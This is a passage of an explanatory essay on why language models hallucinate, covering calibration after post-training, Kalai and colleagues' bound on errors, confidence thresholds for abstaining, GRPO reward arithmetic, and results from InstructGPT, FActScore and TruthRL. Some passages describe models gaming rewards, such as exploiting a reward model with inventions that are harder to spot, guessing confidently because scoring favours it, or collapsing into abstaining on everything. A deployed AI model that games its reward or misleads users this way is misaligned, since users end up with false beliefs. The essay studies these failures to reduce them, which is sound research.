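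Recognizing a name is therefore only a rough substitute for knowing an answer. It works for people the model knows nothing about, but fails for the people and subjects it knows only partly, which users are more likely to ask about. Ferrando and colleagues discarded names on which a model got just one fact right, so their main results don't cover these cases. They also found another feature, in a chat model, that was more active before wrong answers than right ones. Its AUROC was 0.73, which is useful but far from reliable.

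### Calibration before and after post-training

Developers can damage a model's calibration through post-training, which is everything they do to the model after pretraining, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives the best-known example in a pair of charts, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained GPT-4 was well calibrated, but the version after reinforcement learning was noticeably less so.

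Bigger or better models can still have confidence that matches their accuracy more closely than that of earlier models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that, on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's answers were right 93% of the time when it gave them an average probability of 0.96. GPT-3.5's answers were right only 55% of the time at a similar level of confidence.

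Some of the damage is easy to undo. Kadavath and colleagues found that their RLHF models looked badly overconfident, but that setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. A temperature above 1 flattens a model's probabilities without changing their order. With two options, for example, a temperature of 2.5 turns 95% and 5% into about 76% and 24%. So in these models, RLHF had mostly exaggerated the differences between options without reordering them.

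Later models show the same pattern. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 21 percentage points for GPT-4o. Using a small pretrained Gemma model as a guide reduced the gap to 7 points. For a version of Llama 3.1 8B, the same method reduced it from 25 points to 5 on medical questions. But Gemma can only help to show how hard a question is, which is enough to correct average overconfidence but not to identify particular facts that GPT-4o lacks.

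To assess Schulman's argument, we need to know which part of post-training harms calibration. The Llama model was trained with supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) found that DPO had the worst calibration of the methods it compared. In one family of models Nakkiran and colleagues examined, DPO broke the calibration of whole answers, while the version with only supervised fine-tuning stayed better calibrated.

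This fits policy averaging, in which imitation rewards accurate probabilities even while it teaches the model to sound certain. It is harder to reconcile with the simpler idea that imitation damages a model's sense of its uncertainty and training on a score restores it. Preference training has a different target and can push nearly all the probability onto one answer. Schulman's remedy would need a score that rewards good judgment about when to answer, which ordinary preference training doesn't provide.

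### The guessing begins in pretraining

Gao points out that pretraining, too, trains a model to copy people who know more than it does. Kalai and colleagues prove a result that makes this point much more precise.

Suppose the pretraining text contains 100 statements of people's birthdays. Eighty are about celebrities who each appear several times, and the other 20 are about people who each appear once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates the chance that the next such statement will be about somebody new. The estimate is the share of statements whose subject has appeared exactly once, which here is 20%.

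The 20 people whose birthdays appear only once indicate how many people the text has missed. A model can memorize a date it has seen once, but if users ask about people in the same proportions as the text mentions them, about 20% of their questions will be about someone whose birthday the model has never seen. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing right. If the text always gives a date, a model that has learned to write like the text will give one too.

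The theorem states this for any set of facts without a pattern. With at least 99% probability, the error rate of a model trained on N examples satisfies

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here sr is the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer only once. |E_c| is the number of possible wrong answers to question c, which is 364 for birthdays. The third term allows for chance, and δ measures miscalibration.

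With 100 statements, the allowance for chance is so large that the theorem guarantees nothing. With 100 million statements and the same 20% share, the two corrections are about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model must get at least 18% of the questions wrong. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20%, so the bound is nearly as tight as possible.

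A model can escape the bound by being miscalibrated. One that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is a poor imitation of text that always gives a date, so its δ is 1. Pretraining pushes against this. To see why, take all the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/364 and multiply those probabilities by a factor s, then rescale so that everything adds up to 1 again. Kalai and colleagues show that

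$$\delta = \left|\frac{d}{ds}\,L(\hat p_s)\right|_{s=1}$$

where L is the loss and p̂ₛ is the rescaled model. If δ isn't zero, the loss has a slope at that point, and a small change in s would lower it. Training should therefore continue until δ is close to zero. This is the same kind of argument that Nakkiran and colleagues use to explain why pretrained models know how confident to be.

So the training that gives a model good probabilities also makes it guess. Schulman and Gao were both right about pretraining.

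The theorem assumes that the training text is free of errors and that users' questions resemble it. Errors in the text would make hallucination worse, and so would users who ask about obscure people more often than the text mentions them. The theorem applies only to a model that matches its training text. Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucination is inevitable only for such base models, since a system could avoid it by answering from a fixed list and otherwise saying "I don't know". They blame the guessing that remains after post-training on how models are graded.

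### What fine-tuning adds

A small example from Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that the guessing doesn't have to come from fine-tuning. Given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continues with "pickleball". It answers that it doesn't know only in its role as an assistant, which it learned after pretraining, so post-training reduced the guessing in this model.

But fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to express uncertainty. On Talk RL, Schulman described a pretrained model as a kind of ensemble of everyone who wrote on the internet, and fine-tuning as a way to narrow it to one style. Some of those writers say they aren't sure, ask for details or admit they have forgotten. If the demonstrators never do, the model loses these ways of writing. The LLaMA models that Gudibande and colleagues trained on ChatGPT's answers, for example, came to sound authoritative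 almost all the time.

It isn't clear how much useful honesty a model loses when its hedges disappear. Policy averaging implies that a pretrained model hedges where the writers it copies would hedge, and their doubts only partly match the gaps in its own knowledge, so its "I'm not sure" may be as badly placed as its confident claims. The loss is more serious when a model has already learned to abstain in roughly the right places, as in Dai and colleagues' picture experiment, where imitating a better-informed teacher undid much of that caution.

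Fine-tuning on confident answers therefore seems to worsen a fault created in pretraining, by removing the wording that could have revealed it. The experiments on unknown facts show that the model can also lose access to things it knew. Neither harm necessarily destroys the model's internal signal of whether it knows an answer. Liang and colleagues found this signal in models that had already been through chat training, and Gemma's refusals depend on one that existed before chat training.

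Premise 5 is mostly true for the easy cases. A model can usually tell a famous name from an unknown one, and training can make what it writes depend on that difference. The signal is much weaker when the person is familiar but the fact is only half-remembered. If the model can't tell whether it knows the fact, a reward can't teach it to act on that difference.

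## What reward would teach a model to answer only when it should?

Even if a model can tell whether it knows an answer, reinforcement learning will teach it to abstain when it doesn't only if a wrong answer scores worse than an abstention. The size of that difference determines how confident the model must be for answering to have a higher expected reward than abstaining.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

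$$p - L(1-p)$$

This is more than the 0 points for abstaining only if

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

The fraction on the right is the confidence threshold. In the birth-town example, the model gives Porto a probability of 0.5, Braga 0.3 and Faro 0.2. It could always name Porto, or it could draw a town at random with those probabilities, as imitation taught it to.

| Penalty L | Confidence threshold | Average score for "Porto" | Average score for a random draw | Best choice |
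|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.38 | "Porto" |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.24 | "Porto" or abstain (a tie) |
| 3 | 0.75 | −1 | −1.48 | Abstain |
| 9 | 0.9 | −4 | −5.20 | Abstain |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, any guess with a chance of being right scores better than abstaining. A penalty of 1 is a popular choice. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to train models. Anthropic has used the same scoring to evaluate models, according to *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), notes on a lecture by Adam Kalai at MIT. Horokh and Rizzo point out that this score still rewards a model for guessing whenever it is more than 50% sure. A model that followed this rule perfectly could state 100 answers as fact, each with a 51% chance of being right, and get 49 wrong.

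No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note that making up an acronym's meaning does less damage than making up an elevator's weight limit. The stakes can also vary for the same question. A wrong birthday is usually harmless, but Horokh and Rizzo give the example of a hospital that needs the date to verify a patient's treatment. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't specify by how much.

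### Scoring a hedge

Schulman's Berkeley talk included a reward scheme for hedged answers and an experiment with trivia questions, which suit this kind of training because their short answers are easy to check. Such a scheme needs two more scores. Let a right answer with a hedge earn b points, which is less than 1, and let a wrong answer with a hedge lose c points, which is less than L. Hedging then beats abstaining when

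$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

and a plain answer beats a hedged one when

$$p > \frac{L-c}{(L-c)+(1-b)}$$

For example, if L = 3, b = 0.6 and c = 0.4, the model should abstain when its chance of being right is below 40%, hedge between 40% and about 87%, and answer plainly above that. "Possibly Porto" earns 0.1 points on average, compared with −1 for "Porto" and 0 for abstaining.

Hedging is worthwhile at some level of confidence only if c is less than b × L, so a hedge must reduce the penalty by a larger factor than it reduces the reward. If the penalty for a hedged error were 2 points in this example, the model would do best to switch directly from abstaining to plain statements as its confidence rose. If b were almost 1, it would do best to hedge nearly everything.

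Another approach has the model state its confidence as a number. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) reward it with a logarithmic scoring rule. A method described in MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Both rules give the best average score to a model that states its true probability of being right. If the model's answer of Porto has a 50% chance of being right, stating 50% confidence gives an average Brier penalty of 0.25, and stating 95% gives about 0.45.

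With the Brier score alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving an absurd answer and stating a confidence of 0. The MIT method therefore subtracts the Brier score from the usual point for a right answer. A model that accurately states its probability p of being right then earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, which is 0.25 for Porto, 0.09 for Braga and 0 for an absurd answer. It earns the most on average by naming the most likely town and reporting how likely it is.

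This avoids having to choose L, because the user can decide whether 50% is good enough. It can also produce odd sentences, such as "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th," an example from Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper.

### A single step of training

Wei and colleagues train the model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely.

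Suppose we ask the model the same question about a painter eight times. It names the right town once, names a wrong one five times and abstains twice. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0, the average score is (1 − 5)/8 = −0.5. If wrong answers also score 0, the average is 1/8 = 0.125.

| Answer | Number | Three-way score | Relative to average | Right-or-wrong score | Relative to average |
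|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | +1 | +1.5 | 1 | +0.875 |
| Wrong | 5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.125 |
| Abstention | 2 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.125 |

The three-way score makes abstaining more likely on this question, while the right-or-wrong score discourages each abstention exactly as much as each made-up town. Wei and colleagues also divide these differences by the group's standard deviation, which changes the size of the steps but not their direction. Their right-or-wrong reward gives both errors and abstentions −1 instead of 0, but this doesn't change the result because only the differences matter.

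The model learns nothing from the right-or-wrong score on questions it never gets right. If it gives six wrong answers and abstains twice, all eight responses score 0, so none is above or below the average. Training with this score therefore makes abstentions less likely whenever the model gets an answer right and never makes them more likely. With the three-way score, the same two abstentions would be 0.75 above the average.

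The three-way score can also discourage abstention. If the model gave five right answers, one wrong answer and two abstentions, the average score would be +0.5 and each abstention would be 0.5 below it. A step encourages abstention when L times the number of wrong answers exceeds the number of right ones. This happens when the share of attempts that were right is below L/(1 + L), which is also the confidence threshold. Wei and colleagues describe every group with at least one right answer as discouraging abstention, but in the table above, a group with one right answer encourages it.

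This gets around premise 2, because the model's own attempts at each question show which facts it lacks, so nobody has to know this in advance.

However, the single right answer in the table gets a larger boost than the abstentions do. If training repeated this question often enough, the model could learn the painter's birth town. To learn to abstain when it doesn't know, the model has to train on many questions. The right town varies from painter to painter, but "I don't know" stays the same, so training makes that response more likely wherever the model is mostly guessing. This helps with painters outside the training data only if the habit generalizes (premise 4).

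### Grading on right answers alone

Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under any grading system that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else. An abstention always scores 0, while an answer with any chance of being right scores above 0 on average.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its grading guide suggests that "I don't know" may score lower than a passable answer containing a hallucination.

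These tests matter even if a developer trains with a better reward, because developers use test scores to choose between models and training methods. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly everything and gets more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains. But o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy, so a team that ranked the two by accuracy would pick the model that hallucinates more.

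Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question. For example, a question might include the instruction to answer only if more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.) India's JEE exam works this way, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. An equivalent method gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0.75 for abstaining and 0 for an error. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 converts these to 1, 0 and −3.

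Kalai and colleagues want test questions to include the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model will do better than a bold one only if the penalty turns out to be high. If the penalty is given in the question, a single model can do best at every penalty by adjusting how often it answers, which they call behavioral calibration. They also want this done in the main tests that developers already compete on, since developers can easily ignore a separate hallucination test.

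In 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Without a stated penalty, this reduced GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated a penalty of 1, the method raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30. With a stated penalty of 0, a different version of the method, which picks the better of two answers and never abstains, raised the score from 0.50 to 0.51.

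All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. Without the extra method, each scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9, so it would have done better by abstaining on every question.

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested the proposal on 12 versions of small open models from different stages of post-training. Raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 5.5 percentage points, although a higher threshold should produce more abstention. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate at a threshold of 0.75 from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, going from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to the wording rather than the number.

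The models might have failed because they didn't know how likely they were to be right. To check this, Moon told each model the probability that its own answer was correct and asked it whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037. So even a model with perfect knowledge of its own uncertainty may need training to act on a stated penalty.

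That training may not be easy. Moon fine-tuned one model on decisions that depended on the stated threshold, but the model didn't respond consistently to thresholds it hadn't been trained on. A version trained on four thresholds instead of two answered less often as the threshold rose, but it still failed a test Moon had specified in advance.

These results suggest that stating a penalty is not enough to make today's small models follow it. They are weaker evidence against using the proposal to grade models, since a test that models fail can still reward the ones that improve. They also don't rule out the simpler option of training with one fixed penalty, which the model never has to read. But a fixed penalty brings back the problem of the acronym and the elevator. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so the model will sometimes have to judge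 the stakes for itself.

### Always answering and always abstaining

Training can reinforce an abstention only if the model produces one. If the model abstains 1% of the time, a group of eight answers has about an 8% chance of including an abstention. At 0.1%, the chance is less than 1%.

Fine-tuning can stop a model from abstaining. Without further training, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on about 15% of the questions in one of Wei and colleagues' factual tests. After they fine-tuned it on correct answers, it never abstained. Reinforcement learning starting from the fine-tuned model would have had no abstentions to reward. This is a milder form of the problem in Poisoned Doors, where the player has to discover a whole code. Goldberg's remedy, demonstrating "I don't know" before reinforcement learning, should bring some abstentions back.

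A model can also get stuck at the other extreme. If all eight of its answers to a question are abstentions, they all score 0, so training has nothing to reinforce even if the model knew the answer. A high penalty makes this more likely. Suppose, as before, that a model knows 60 answers out of 100, and assume that all its guesses at the other 40 are wrong. It might have no idea which are which, or it might have a signal that is right 85% of the time, in which case it would give 51 right answers and 6 wrong ones. Its total score would be:

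| Penalty L | Answers everything | Follows the 85% signal | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 45 | 0 |
| 3 | −60 | 33 | 0 |
| 9 | −300 | −3 | 0 |

With a penalty of 9, even a fairly good signal falls short, because 51 right answers out of 57 is 89.5%, just under the 90% threshold. Unless the model can pick out a smaller set of questions it is surer about, its best policy is to stop answering. Moon cites work by Che and colleagues in which reinforcement learning did lead to this result. Increasing the penalty raises how sure the model must be before it answers, but doesn't by itself make the model more discerning. The quality of its signal still limits how many useful answers it can give at that level.

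Developers might start with a low penalty for wrong answers and raise it as the model gets better at separating what it knows from what it doesn't. Goldberg suggests high scores for right answers, fairly low ones for abstentions and strongly negative ones for wrong answers, but calls excessive abstention an open research question.

### What human rankings leave out

So far, the score has come from a source that has the right answer. In ordinary RLHF, it comes from a reward model trained on people's rankings. The Decoder reports Schulman's concern that such a model predicts which of two answers is better but gives no useful signal of how much better.

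In the InstructGPT design, the gap between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers the higher-scoring one. Suppose 90% of raters prefer a right answer to an abstention, and 90% prefer an abstention to a wrong answer. Both gaps are then ln 9, or about 2.2, equivalent to a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 50%. For a penalty of 3, the gap between abstentions and errors would have to be three times as large, so about 99.9% of raters would have to prefer the abstention, which is odds of 729 to 1. A penalty of 9 would need odds of about 387 million to 1.

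The size of the gap therefore reflects how much the raters agree and is a poor measure of how harmful an error is. If they prefer abstaining to a made-up acronym as often as they prefer it to a made-up elevator limit, the reward model learns the same penalty for both.

Raters also have to notice the error. They may lack the information to check a claim, and Mitchell writes in a Stanford dissertation that annotators often prefer a more eloquent answer to a more factual one. If 60% of raters prefer a convincing false birthplace to "I don't know", the false answer scores about 0.4 points above the abstention. The penalty for a false answer is then negative, so reinforcement learning would teach the model to guess, however unlikely the guess is to be right, even if imitation hadn't.

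Goldberg proposes reusing the demonstrations as an answer key. The model writes its own answer, and another model checks whether it agrees with the demonstrator's. In the Han Solo example, the model's answer would be scored against "Solo", so the model would no longer have to copy that word whether or not it knows the film. Language models can make this comparison well for short answers. In Moon's study, a model grader agreed with carefully checked labels on 97.1% of 240 replies, compared with 83.8% for a program that followed fixed matching rules.

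A few random grading mistakes wouldn't matter much. If the grader marked 3% of wrong answers as right, a penalty of 9 would produce a threshold of 89.7% instead of 90%. But if the grader tends to mark a certain style of wrong answer as right, training rewards that style and makes it more common, so the mistakes don't stay random.

Schulman's ICML talk was about proxy objectives, the measurable stand-ins that developers optimize when they can't measure what they want. According to *Specifying objectives in RLHF*, an Interconnects newsletter article about the talk, he described over-optimization as the point where raising the proxy stops improving the true objective and starts to make it worse. For hallucination, the true objective might be that users end up with accurate beliefs. Raters' preferences are a proxy for that, and the reward model is a proxy for those preferences. Optimizing the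 reward model's score could at first make the language model more honest by removing its most obvious inventions, but later gains in score could come from inventions that are harder to spot.

Interconnects also discusses using user behavior as feedback, such as asking for a new answer or closing the tab. This would help with errors that annoy users, but someone who believes a false claim about where a person was born has no reason to complain. Schulman suggested having AI systems help the raters check answers, because raters were already struggling to keep up with the models. An assistant that looks up each claim would directly help with premise 6, provided it doesn't make the same mistakes as the model.

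### Long answers

An answer naming a birth town makes one claim, but a biography might make dozens. Suppose a biography makes ten, each with an independent 90% chance of being true. The chance that all ten are true is 35%. If a single falsehood makes the whole answer count as an error, then with a penalty of 1 the model has a higher expected reward if it declines to write the biography, even though on average nine of the ten claims would be true.

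Scoring each claim separately fixes this. With a penalty of 3, the model should include the claims it gives more than a 75% chance of being true and leave out or hedge the rest. But somebody has to split the answer into claims and check each one, and a single total doesn't identify which claim lost points. Adding up the scores also rewards padding, since every safe but useless fact earns another point. Human raters can also encourage padding, because they often prefer longer answers.

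Claims also differ in importance, but a count of true and false claims would give a wrong date in a footnote the same weight as a wrong drug dose. Schulman pointed out that an answer can mislead people without containing anything strictly false, and a count would miss that too.

*Linguistic Calibration of Longform Generations* instead scores a long answer by its effect on readers, with the aim that they make well-calibrated forecasts from it. For example, a doctor might read a model's clinical note and estimate which condition the patient has. If the model isn't sure, the doctor should forecast better when it spreads its confidence over several plausible conditions than when it confidently names the wrong one. This method rewards well-placed hedges without anyone scoring each one. It also penalizes misleading answers, as long as the forecasting questions cover the misleading point.

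### Staying close to the imitated model

A small calculation shows how strongly the usual penalty for moving away from the imitation-trained model can resist corrections to calibration, as Gao warned. If β is the strength of the penalty, training that maximizes the average score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model ends up with

$$q(y) \propto q_0(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

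where q₀(y) is the probability that the imitation-trained model gave to answer y, and r(y) is that answer's average score.

Suppose the model says "Porto" 99% of the time and abstains 1% of the time. With L = 3, "Porto" earns −1 on average and abstaining earns 0, so the model should always abstain. How often it abstains after training depends on β.

| Strength of penalty β | Abstains after training |
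|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% |

With a strong penalty, the model still guesses almost as often as before, even though the reward is correct and training has fully optimized its objective. If the imitation-trained model never abstains, q₀ is zero for abstentions and no value of β helps. Policy averaging predicts that an ideal learner will never abstain if its demonstrator always answered.

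A small β lets the model correct its overconfidence but also gives the model more freedom to exploit mistakes in the reward. Gao therefore doubted that adjusting β would be enough. Scoring with an answer key eases this trade-off because it leaves less to exploit than a reward model trained on what people find convincing.

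## Has reinforcement learning reduced hallucination in practice?

When OpenAI first compared imitation with reinforcement learning, the model trained by imitation alone made things up less often. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's post announcing InstructGPT, reports hallucination rates on customer prompts of 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% for the version with only supervised fine-tuning and 17.2% for InstructGPT, which also had reinforcement learning. The InstructGPT paper gives 21% for InstructGPT, which makes the gap slightly wider. One of Goldberg's readers cited this result against Schulman's argument in 2023.

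### Explaining the InstructGPT result

Another reader of Goldberg's post replied that the paper's chart pools models of three sizes, and that the paper's breakdown shows the supervised model ahead only at the largest size, 175 billion parameters, and only by a small margin. But a small lead at one size couldn't make InstructGPT's overall rate more than twice as high, as OpenAI's figures show, unless the raters judged very different numbers of answers at each size. The reply casts some doubt on how general the gap is, but it doesn't account for the overall difference.

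The hallucination rate fell by four fifths. A better explanation for this is that the tasks were closed-domain, so copying the demonstrators trained the model to stick to a supplied text rather than to make things up.

Reinforcement learning then seems to have undone some of that. Ouyang and colleagues had asked their contractors to put helpfulness first when ranking answers for training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. A reward model trained on such rankings could score a full summary with an invented detail higher than a thin one without it.

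The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The supervised model went through the demonstrations 16 times, while the reinforcement-learned models started from a different version that went through them twice, with some pretraining text mixed in.

The same paper reports results on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. This test is closer to what Schulman was talking about because the model has to answer from memory. The table shows the share of answers that an automatic grader judged true. The last column is InstructGPT, for which OpenAI also mixed pretraining text into the reinforcement learning.

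| Parameters | GPT-3 | Supervised only | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning plus pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 31.2% | 32.4% | 54.6% | 29.7% |
| 6 billion | 22.0% | 43.6% | 58.6% | 47.6% |
| 175 billion | 28.4% | 51.5% | 75.5% | 71.2% |

Here InstructGPT, which was trained with reinforcement learning, gave true answers more often than the supervised model at every size except the smallest. The gap is wider if an answer also has to be informative. At the largest size, 27.1% of the supervised model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 68.9% of InstructGPT's.

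But the prompt can reverse this ranking. When the prompt included sample questions and told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain, 85.2% of the large supervised model's answers were true, compared with 61.0% of InstructGPT's. InstructGPT still gave more answers that were both true and informative (31.5% against 20.6%). TruthfulQA is also an imperfect test of the argument, because a model can fail it by repeating a myth that was common in its training data, even if it has also learned the correct answer.

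So the InstructGPT results don't refute Schulman and give him little support, because the reward measured what people preferred. Later researchers have tested rewards designed to favor true answers.

### Scoring the facts in long answers

Kang and colleagues followed their supervised experiments with reinforcement learning on the same exam questions. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. One copy of Llama 2 7B also lost 3 points for abstaining, while another lost nothing for abstaining. A blind guess among four options scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average, so guessing was better than abstaining for the first copy but worse for the second. As expected, when the questions became less familiar, the first copy drifted toward random guessing and the second toward abstaining.

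They then turned to biographies and plot summaries of books and films. An automatic checker called FActScore split each answer into separate claims and looked them up. Each true claim earned 2 points and each false one lost 3. The checker was too slow to use on every answer during training, so the researchers trained reward models to predict its score.

A reward model is also a language model, so it can't check facts it doesn't know. The researchers trained a standard reward model on answers from GPT-3.5, labeled with FActScore scores. Because GPT-3.5 was a separate model with its own knowledge, some of those answers scored highly for facts that Llama couldn't verify. The reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims high scores, whether or not they were true. This is Schulman's problem again, now in the reward model, which becomes overconfident because its training data reflects another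 model's knowledge.

To fix this, they trained a second reward model on Llama's own answers. Most of what Llama wrote about unfamiliar topics was false, so this "conservative" reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores. The table shows the share of claims in the final answers that were true.

| Task | Supervised only | Standard reward model | Conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
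| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Plot summaries | 45% | 54% | 80% |

With the conservative reward model, the share of false facts in plot summaries fell from 55% to 20%, while the model stated at least as many true facts as the supervised model did. It mostly became vaguer about unfamiliar subjects. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old puppet show, the supervised model described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The reinforcement-learned model wrote that it was a series of short films featuring puppets, which is at least right about the puppets. Kang and colleagues don't report how often the models declined to answer.

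The improvement is large, and the comparison is much cleaner than OpenAI's because both reinforcement-learned models started from the supervised one. But it isn't purely a comparison between imitation and reinforcement learning, because FActScore's marks shaped the reward models but not the supervised model. In this experiment, the choice of reward model mattered more than the choice to use reinforcement learning at all. In plot summaries, reinforcement learning with the standard reward model raised the share of true facts by 9 percentage points, and switching to the conservative one raised it by another 26.

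### Rewarding abstention on short questions

Liang and colleagues also built the reward model from the model it would score, starting from the five chat models whose internal activity they had probed. For each training question, a program graded the model's own answers using the probe, the known answer and how well the answers agreed with each other. If the model seemed to have learned the fact, the program ranked a right answer above an expression of doubt. Otherwise, it ranked the expression of doubt above an invented answer. The program's grades matched a human annotator's on 81% of 200 examples, so roughly one grade in five may have been wrong.

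The researchers addressed two obstacles to this kind of training. They added the first few words of the preferred answer to some prompts to make sure the models sometimes admitted doubt. They also set the penalty for moving away from the starting model to zero, which removed the resistance that Gao had worried about.

Scores on TruthfulQA rose modestly for four of the five models, by 0.8 to 5.4 percentage points, and fell by 0.6 points for the larger Llama 2 model. Average scores on eight tests of knowledge and reasoning rose slightly for all five, so the training doesn't appear to have reduced their general ability. But Liang and colleagues don't report abstention rates, and they didn't train a supervised model on the same questions for comparison.

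Wei and colleagues provide both in their experiments with TruthRL. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on questions from CRAG, a factual benchmark, then tested it on CRAG and three other sets of factual questions. Their baselines include a method by Xu and colleagues (2024) that uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to refuse questions it can't answer. The table gives averages over all four sets when the model had to answer from memory. The last column is the share of attempted answers that were right.

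| Further training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Supervised, correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 25% |
| Supervised, some "I don't know" | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% | 26% |
| Xu and colleagues' method | 24.9% | 34.7% | 40.4% | 42% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
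| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

The first two rows show Llama before and after it learned to copy correct answers, a comparison that most of the experiments on unknown facts lacked. As Schulman's argument predicts, Llama stopped abstaining after this training, and its errors rose by 22 percentage points.

Some of those errors probably have another cause, because the model also got fewer questions right. The answers it copied contained no reasoning, and its accuracy on a test of school mathematics dropped from 83% to 16%. It had apparently learned to answer without reasoning first, which would also lower its accuracy on factual questions that take several steps.

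Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward produced the most right answers of any method in the table. It also eliminated abstention as completely as imitation did and left the model with more errors than it had before training. This result counts against the idea that reinforcement learning inherently cures hallucination. The model practiced on its own answers, as Schulman recommended, but it learned to guess because the reward favored guessing.

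The three-way reward changed only the score for abstaining, and errors fell from 63.3% to 20.5%. Compared with the untrained model, Llama gave up about one percentage point of right answers and got rid of 33 points of wrong ones. When it did answer, it was right 60% of the time instead of 38%, so it must have learned something about which questions to skip. The supervised model that learned to say "I don't know" abstained almost as often, but its remaining answers were no more accurate than before. It was skipping questions more or less at random. (For that baseline, the researchers replaced the answer to every question that the model had failed 256 times in a row.)

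Training on a preference score can improve results on one test but not others. In the RLHF row, errors fell from 44.5% to 35.3% on CRAG, where the training questions came from, but rose on the other three tests.

With Qwen 2.5 7B, a model of similar size, the three-way reward cut errors from 61.4% to 12.9%, but right answers also fell, from 22.7% to 18.6%, and the model declined to answer 68.5% of the questions. Declining that often may be correct for a small model that knows fewer than a quarter of the answers, but few people would want to use such a model.

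The loss of right answers is easier to see when the model can draw on search results. Wei and colleagues repeated the tests with retrieved documents supplied with each question. Llama then got 52.2% right and 47.7% wrong with the right-or-wrong reward, against 44.4% right and 18.8% wrong with the three-way one. The three-way reward therefore lowered wrong answers by about 29 percentage points and right answers by about 8. Whether that is a good trade depends on the penalty for being wrong, which the researchers' main score sets at 1, the same value they used in training.

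They also varied the reward for abstaining, which moves the confidence threshold. These figures are for CRAG with documents supplied.

| Points for abstaining | Confidence threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model's behavior changed much as the formula predicts. From the second row to the third, the share of questions it answered fell by 9.7 percentage points, and 6.1 of those points would have been correct answers. That is 63%, which is what we would expect if the model had stopped answering questions it was between 50% and 75% sure about. From the first row to the second, only about 13% of the dropped answers were right, while the formula predicts 25% to 50%, so the model in the first row was guessing a bit more than even its lenient standard justified.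 These figures are rough because the rows come from separate training runs.

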